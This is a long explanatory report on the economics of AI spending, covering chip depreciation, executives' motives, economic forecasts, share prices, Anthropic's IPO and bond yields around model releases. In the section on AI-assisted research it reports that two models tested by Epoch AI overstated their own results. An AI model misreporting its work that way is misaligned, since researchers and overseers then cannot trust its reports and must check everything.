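In the third year the company spends $190 billion more than it earns, whatever useful life it assumes for the chips. Whether the investment was good depends on how long the chips actually last. Chips bought for $100 earn $180 if they last six years, but only $90 if they become worthless after three. While most of the chips are new, the accounts cannot show how long they will last.

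Companies have both raised and lowered their estimates of how long their equipment will last. Google raised its estimate for servers from four years to six in 2023, which reduced that year's depreciation by about $3.9 billion. In 2025 Meta moved to five and a half years and expected this to reduce its depreciation by about $2.9 billion, while Amazon lowered its estimate for some equipment from six years to five because AI was advancing quickly. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two or three years, and that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

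Rents for older chips rose in much of 2026, which is evidence against such short useful lives. An owner has reason to keep a chip running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of electricity, space and maintenance. If an old chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run, its rent could fall by three-quarters before the owner would do better to switch it off.

An old chip can be profitable and still not be worth keeping. If a data centre cannot get more electricity, each old chip uses power that could run a new one. If the new chip does, say, four times as much work with the same power, the owner may replace a working chip early, provided the extra income covers the price of the new one.

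High rents also reflect a shortage, which may not last for the six years that some companies assume their chips will be useful. If supply catches up, the rent on old chips could fall quickly, because customers can get the same work done more cheaply on new ones. Companies would then have to shorten the assumed lives of their chips and report lower profits. This would not use any cash, but it could make lenders more cautious about financing the next data centre. The user cost formula given earlier measures the loss more fully than depreciation does, because it includes interest and the expected fall in the price of new chips.

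### AI that helps with AI research

AI can also reduce the cost of research by doing some of the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, which resemble parts of AI research, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

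Models do much worse when they have to come up with a new idea. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results, so a researcher would have had to check their work.

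People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but the experiment is still a reason to prefer measured results to researchers' own estimates.

Even a large speedup in coding has a limited effect on the total cost of research. Suppose staff account for a third of a research budget and compute for the rest, and programming takes half of the staff's time. If AI doubles the speed of programming, the company saves a quarter of its staff costs, or about 8% of the budget. If AI did all the staff's work for free, the company would save only a third of the budget, because the experiments would still need the same chips. It would save more if AI also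 found ways to learn more from each experiment, but the cost of the AI's own compute would offset some of the savings.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus describes a strategy of having AI improve the next generation of AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that strategy fails. A company in that position has little reason to return the savings to its shareholders, because it can gain more by running additional experiments. This makes compute an even larger share of research costs.

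## Stated motives, forecasts and asset prices

Companies spend this much on AI because of the profits they expect, but their accounts don't record those expectations. Executives describe what they expect in essays and earnings calls, economists publish forecasts, and the prices investors pay for shares and bonds reflect what investors expect.

### What OpenAI says it is building

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to describing a market, since it counts only work that somebody would pay for. But the charter also says that OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance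 of the rival succeeding within two years. The promise commits OpenAI to little for now, because OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the economic argument in an essay of February 2025, *Three Observations*:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
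- The social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", so Altman saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

The first observation means that each equal step in intelligence takes a fixed multiple of the resources the previous step took, say ten times as much. Whether the next step is worth taking depends on how fast value grows. The table assumes that the first step costs $1 billion and creates $4 billion of value.

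| Spending | Value, if each step multiplies it by 5 | Value, if each step multiplies it by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $32 trillion |

In the middle column, investment stops making sense at about $100 billion, while in the last column each step is a better investment than the one before. The case for ever-larger spending therefore depends on the third observation, which Altman gave no figures to support.

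For the second observation, Altman cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list price for input tokens fell only sixfold, from $30 per million at GPT-4's launch to $5 at GPT-4o's. Altman's figure better fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and less capable model that launched at $0.15.

The essay also compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people rarely think about the companies that make it. Benefits spread that widely would be good for society, but the comparison is a strange one to offer investors, who need AI companies to keep some of them.

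### The fear of investing too little

On an earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, partly because Google could find other uses for spare capacity. In September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk.

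Suppose a data centre loses $30 billion if demand disappoints, while a company without one misses $120 billion of profit if demand arrives. Building is the better choice if the chance of strong demand exceeds 20%:

30 ÷ (30 + 120) = 0.2

A company can therefore think that demand will probably disappoint and still build, so its spending does not prove that it expects success.

The calculation assumes that the company can rent out or reuse most of what it doesn't need. If its rivals have overbuilt too, rents will collapse and the loss might be $60 billion, which raises the threshold to 33%. Some of the $120 billion would come from rivals, so the industry as a whole has less to lose from building slowly than each company does.

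### Mission, rivalry and curiosity

People in AI describe other motives besides profit. When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House in January 2025, they said it would secure American leadership in AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that democracies need to stay ahead of China. Scientists also want to make discoveries. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's models, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he continued his work despite his worries because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

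In April 2026 OpenAI offered a moral reason for its spending. Its *Our principles* acknowledges that buying huge amounts of compute may "look weird", and a passage quoted by Euronews (2026) attributes such decisions to the company's "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that the principles also justify OpenAI's business decisions. Altman contrasts a future where a few companies control superintelligence with one where its power is spread among the people, but he does not suggest many competing providers as an alternative.

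Executives explain their motives to investors, recruits and regulators, who want to hear different things. Their companies' actions often fit several motives. For example, OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna made AI more widely available, as the company's mission requires, and put pressure on Anthropic.

The motives would lead to different behaviour if expected profits fell. A founder who wanted to make discoveries or beat China might carry on, but would still need someone to pay for the chips. Governments might fund them for strategic reasons, but most private investors would not, so expected profit limits spending even at companies whose leaders care more about other goals.

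### What economists and AI experts expect

Forecasters with less to gain from optimism expect much smaller economic effects. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed several groups about the American economy between October 2025 and February 2026. The sample included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public, according to a summary with the same title by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026).

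Respondents chose between three descriptions of AI in 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people.

| Progress by 2030 | Software | Other abilities | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47% |
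| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | AI writes prize-quality books; robots can help in any home or factory | 14% |

The median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of 2.5%, above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%. If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, which would make the economy 25% larger in 2050. Many economists doubted that AI would spread quickly, because earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity. They also pointed to an ageing population, shortages of energy and chips, and work that still needs people.

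AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, and economists gave it 61%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from different views of how quickly AI would improve. It may therefore remain unclear whether the investment will be profitable even if models improve.

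The answers may already be out of date for software. In November 2026, the best models METR tested completed 27-hour tasks, equal to more than three working days, half the time. That appears to go beyond the slow scenario, although METR's tasks have checkable answers and freelance jobs can be messier.

Median forecasts also leave out the outcomes that matter most to investors. For the rapid scenario, economists gave an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%. After 25 years, an economy growing 1% a year would be 28% larger, while one growing 7% a year would be more than five times its original size. An investor might reasonably bet on the high end without thinking it likely.

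Even a much larger economy may be worth little to today's investors if the growth comes late. In the rapid scenario, output in 2050 would be $11 trillion higher than in the economists' main forecast. If AI companies kept 10% of that extra output as profit, they would earn $1.1 trillion that year, which is worth about $110 billion today at a discount rate of 10%.

The wording of a survey can greatly change its results. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes a survey of European economists about AI and global growth over the next decade. About 64% chose the answer that growth would increase "to 4–6%", but many of them commented that they expected a smaller increase. The rest said growth would not change.

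*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median member of a panel of 339 experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Assisting with work is different from doing it. If AI saved a fifth of the time in those hours, it would replace 3.6% of the work, which is less than the 5% used in the earlier calculation of expected profit.

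Some of AI's value may never become revenue. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel's tenth-round forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Patients would gain far more from this than AI companies could charge them.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) inferred expectations from spending instead of asking about them. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and will probably spend roughly twice that in 2026, which puts them at risk of bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculated how large a productivity boom would justify the investment, and their results imply that expected growth is high but very uncertain. But this method assumes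 that firms invest only when they expect a good return, so it would overstate the optimism of a company that builds mainly because it fears falling behind.

### What a share price can show

A share price depends on expected profits and the return investors require, so it can rise because interest rates fall. It reflects only what the company's owners will receive.

Investors may even pay more for a share than they expect to get back. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, presents a model in which people buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking away their income. (An AI system generated the paper, apart from a preface by Chen.) For example, suppose a share will be worth $200 if AI displaces most workers, which has a 10% chance, and $50 otherwise. Its expected value is $65. But if a dollar is worth three times as much to investors who have lost their jobs, they would pay up to $87.50,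 ignoring interest:

(0.1 × 3 × 200 + 0.9 × 50) ÷ (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 87.5

High prices for AI shares could therefore partly reflect fear of AI. Price changes around a particular event are easier to interpret than price levels, provided nothing else important happened at the same time.

### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released R1, a much cheaper model, on 20 January 2025, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Many investors evidently feared that developers would need fewer chips.

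DeepSeek had described its cheap training methods in December, when it released V3, the model behind R1, but the shares fell only after its chatbot reached the top of Apple's app chart. Investors were apparently reacting to the attention as much as to new information.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by citing the Jevons paradox. He predicted that use of AI would soar as it became more efficient, making it "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Epoch AI agreed that spending on compute would probably rise but criticised the analogy, because the effect of efficiency varies between markets. More efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, whereas better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money.

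Amodei made a different argument in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He wrote that training costs had been falling for years and that DeepSeek's V3 roughly fit the trend. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, developers spend the savings on smarter models because these are worth so much more. A developer that could train last year's $100 million model for $25 million might instead spend $1 billion on a model that would have cost $4 billion a year earlier.

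Nadella's argument depends on customers buying many more answers, while Amodei's depends on developers wanting better models. Both men also had an interest in the outcome, because Microsoft was building data centres and Anthropic needed investors to fund larger training runs.

Spending then rose as they had predicted. Just before the crash, Meta had announced plans to spend $60–65 billion in 2025, and in April it raised that forecast to $64–72 billion. Together, the four largest cloud companies spent far more in 2025 than in 2024. Nvidia's shares reached a new record in June, and in October it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

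Investors who sold on 27 January therefore misjudged demand for chips over the following year. But efficiency may not have caused the increase in demand, since reasoning models such as R1 also use more compute per answer and companies had planned much of the spending before R1 appeared.

Nvidia's recovery is weak evidence that falling AI prices are good for AI developers, because Nvidia sells the compute that developers buy. If AI becomes a "commodity", in Nadella's word, developers may earn hardly any profit however much customers buy.

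### What Anthropic's buyers paid for

Until November 2026, investors who wanted to bet on a frontier developer mostly had to buy shares in a chipmaker or a cloud company. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, from the Associated Press, reports that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, or 22 times its yearly sales rate at the end of October.

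One can work backwards from this value to the profits it requires. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends for five years. Anthropic must then be worth $2.8 trillion in 2031. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, the company must earn about $113 billion a year. At a 30% profit margin, that requires $376 billion of yearly revenue, almost five times the October rate.

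That growth looks modest for a company whose revenue rose 13.6-fold in a year, but the required profit is very sensitive to prices. If Anthropic had to charge 10% less in 2031 and sold the same amount, it would lose $38 billion of revenue and, because its costs would stay the same, a third of its profit. Investors who believed that prices would keep falling faster than costs would have little reason to pay $83.

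Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week, and that by 4 December they were about 45% above it, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion. The company's long-term prospects can hardly have changed that much in two weeks. The offering included only about 5% of its shares, so a small group of buyers and sellers can move the price a lot.

### The autumn sell-off

Anthropic went public while other AI shares were falling. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported worries about how companies would finance their spending, whether it would earn a return, and whether the Democrats' victory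 in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

Phillips attributed the market's swings at least partly to falling token prices and the high cost of providing AI. He expected rising borrowing costs and tighter regulation of construction to raise that cost.

Nobody has measured how much of the sell-off came from falling prices, but the timing suggests that they were not enough to cause it on their own. Silicon Data's token index had dropped to less than half its summer high by the end of August, yet the Nasdaq still reached a record in October. In the autumn, spending on OpenRouter and among Ramp's customers almost stopped growing. Investors may have accepted lower prices as long as they expected additional use to make up for them.

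Interest rates may also have contributed. 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese report on forecasts by American banks, says that most of the banks' economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates two or three times within four months. If investors require a return of 11% instead of 10%, a company whose profits grow by 5% a year loses 17% of its value, even with unchanged prospects.

Lower share prices could reduce spending on AI by making it harder to raise money. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a survey from the end of November in which macroeconomists considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next American recession. Their most common forecast was for the recession to start in 2029 or later. Econbrowser noted that a fall in AI spending would be hard to separate from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up between a third and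 a half of the S&P 500's value.

So far the companies have not announced cuts to their investment. According to Econbrowser, the largest cloud companies plan to increase capital expenditure by $500 billion above the 2026 level. JPMorgan's economists expect AI spending to slow gently in 2027, but they compared the American economy to a plane flying on one engine. In September, before the sell-off, the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) described AI as the leading source of optimism and called the outlook for AI investment uncertain.

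### Why explosive growth should raise interest rates

Government bonds may be a better guide than shares to whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, because bond payments don't depend on which AI company succeeds. Chow and colleagues argued that the prospect of either explosive growth or human extinction should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save. They would rather borrow and spend some of the money now, so lenders can charge more. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. A standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, expresses both effects:

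r = ρ + γ × g + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. The constant γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, gives a rate of 31%.

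In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly wrong. They found evidence from several countries that higher expected growth went with higher long-term rates.

However, a moderate chance of explosive growth would have little effect on bond yields. The table applies the formula to a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity. It assumes that explosive growth would start in ten years and continue until the bond matures.

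| Chance of explosive growth | Yearly real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 20.9% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth lowers the bond's value by about 10%, and spreading that loss over 30 years adds less than half a percentage point to the yield. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but investors could still think it likely enough to justify buying AI shares. Even if the 3.5% growth in the economists' rapid scenario were certain, it would raise rates by only about one percentage point.

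Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth brings valuable new products, such as treatments that extend life by decades, people may want to save for them.

The distribution of wealth also matters for interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumed that wealthier households would control more of AI's future labour. Households would then compete to own capital, and one-year interest rates might reach 10–16%. A year later, Maresca used a different model and found that safe interest rates could instead fall to nearly zero, even as economic growth rose from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

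Rates can also rise because companies borrow to build data centres. Horwich (2026) found in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that this borrowing was pushing American rates up, although weaker housing investment was offsetting it. Higher rates would therefore not prove that investors expect explosive growth.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how bond yields changed when investors received news about AI, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. (An earlier version circulated in 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*.) Under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise if good news about AI raises expected growth.

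Yields on some long-term government bonds instead fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates in the same years and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, changes as extreme as the real ones occurred about 4% of the time, after an adjustment for testing many bonds. Over 30 days on either side, they occurred 13% of the time, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

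The researchers also used Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, to judge whether each release was good or bad news about AI progress. Yields fell around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner, but did not clearly change around the other 13. The result held up in several checks, such as leaving out individual releases and accounting for other economic news. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 showed a similar pattern.

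Under a standard model, the average release reduced expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that would total 1.5 points, most of the economy's normal growth. Such pessimism seems implausible when investors were paying record prices for AI shares. The model is also consistent with the average release lowering the chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

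Other explanations don't require such pessimism. In Maresca's second model, AI could make shareholders richer while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. If the gains go to wealthy households that save much of their income, demand for safe bonds could also rise.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron proposed that good news about AI makes government debt safer. When growth slows, the American government saves only about eight cents in spending for each dollar of tax revenue it loses, so faster growth improves its finances. They calculated that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make the debt $1.3 trillion more valuable and could reduce yields by about 0.7 points. The ten-year bond yield fell by 0.066 points in the days around a release, and a rise in expected growth of only about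 0.01 points could explain that fall.

This explanation works only if investors believe that Congress won't use the money for tax cuts. It is also hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that the price of insurance against an American government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, though the contracts they studied covered only five years.

The estimated effect on yields also depends on which AI models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, replicated the fall in yields around the releases in the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, but found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median open-weight release. When both sets of releases were included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Yields may rise after open-weight releases because these models spread AI's benefits more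 widely, so more people expect to become richer and feel less need to save. If so, bond yields may depend on who is expected to receive the gains from AI as well as on how large those gains are expected to be.
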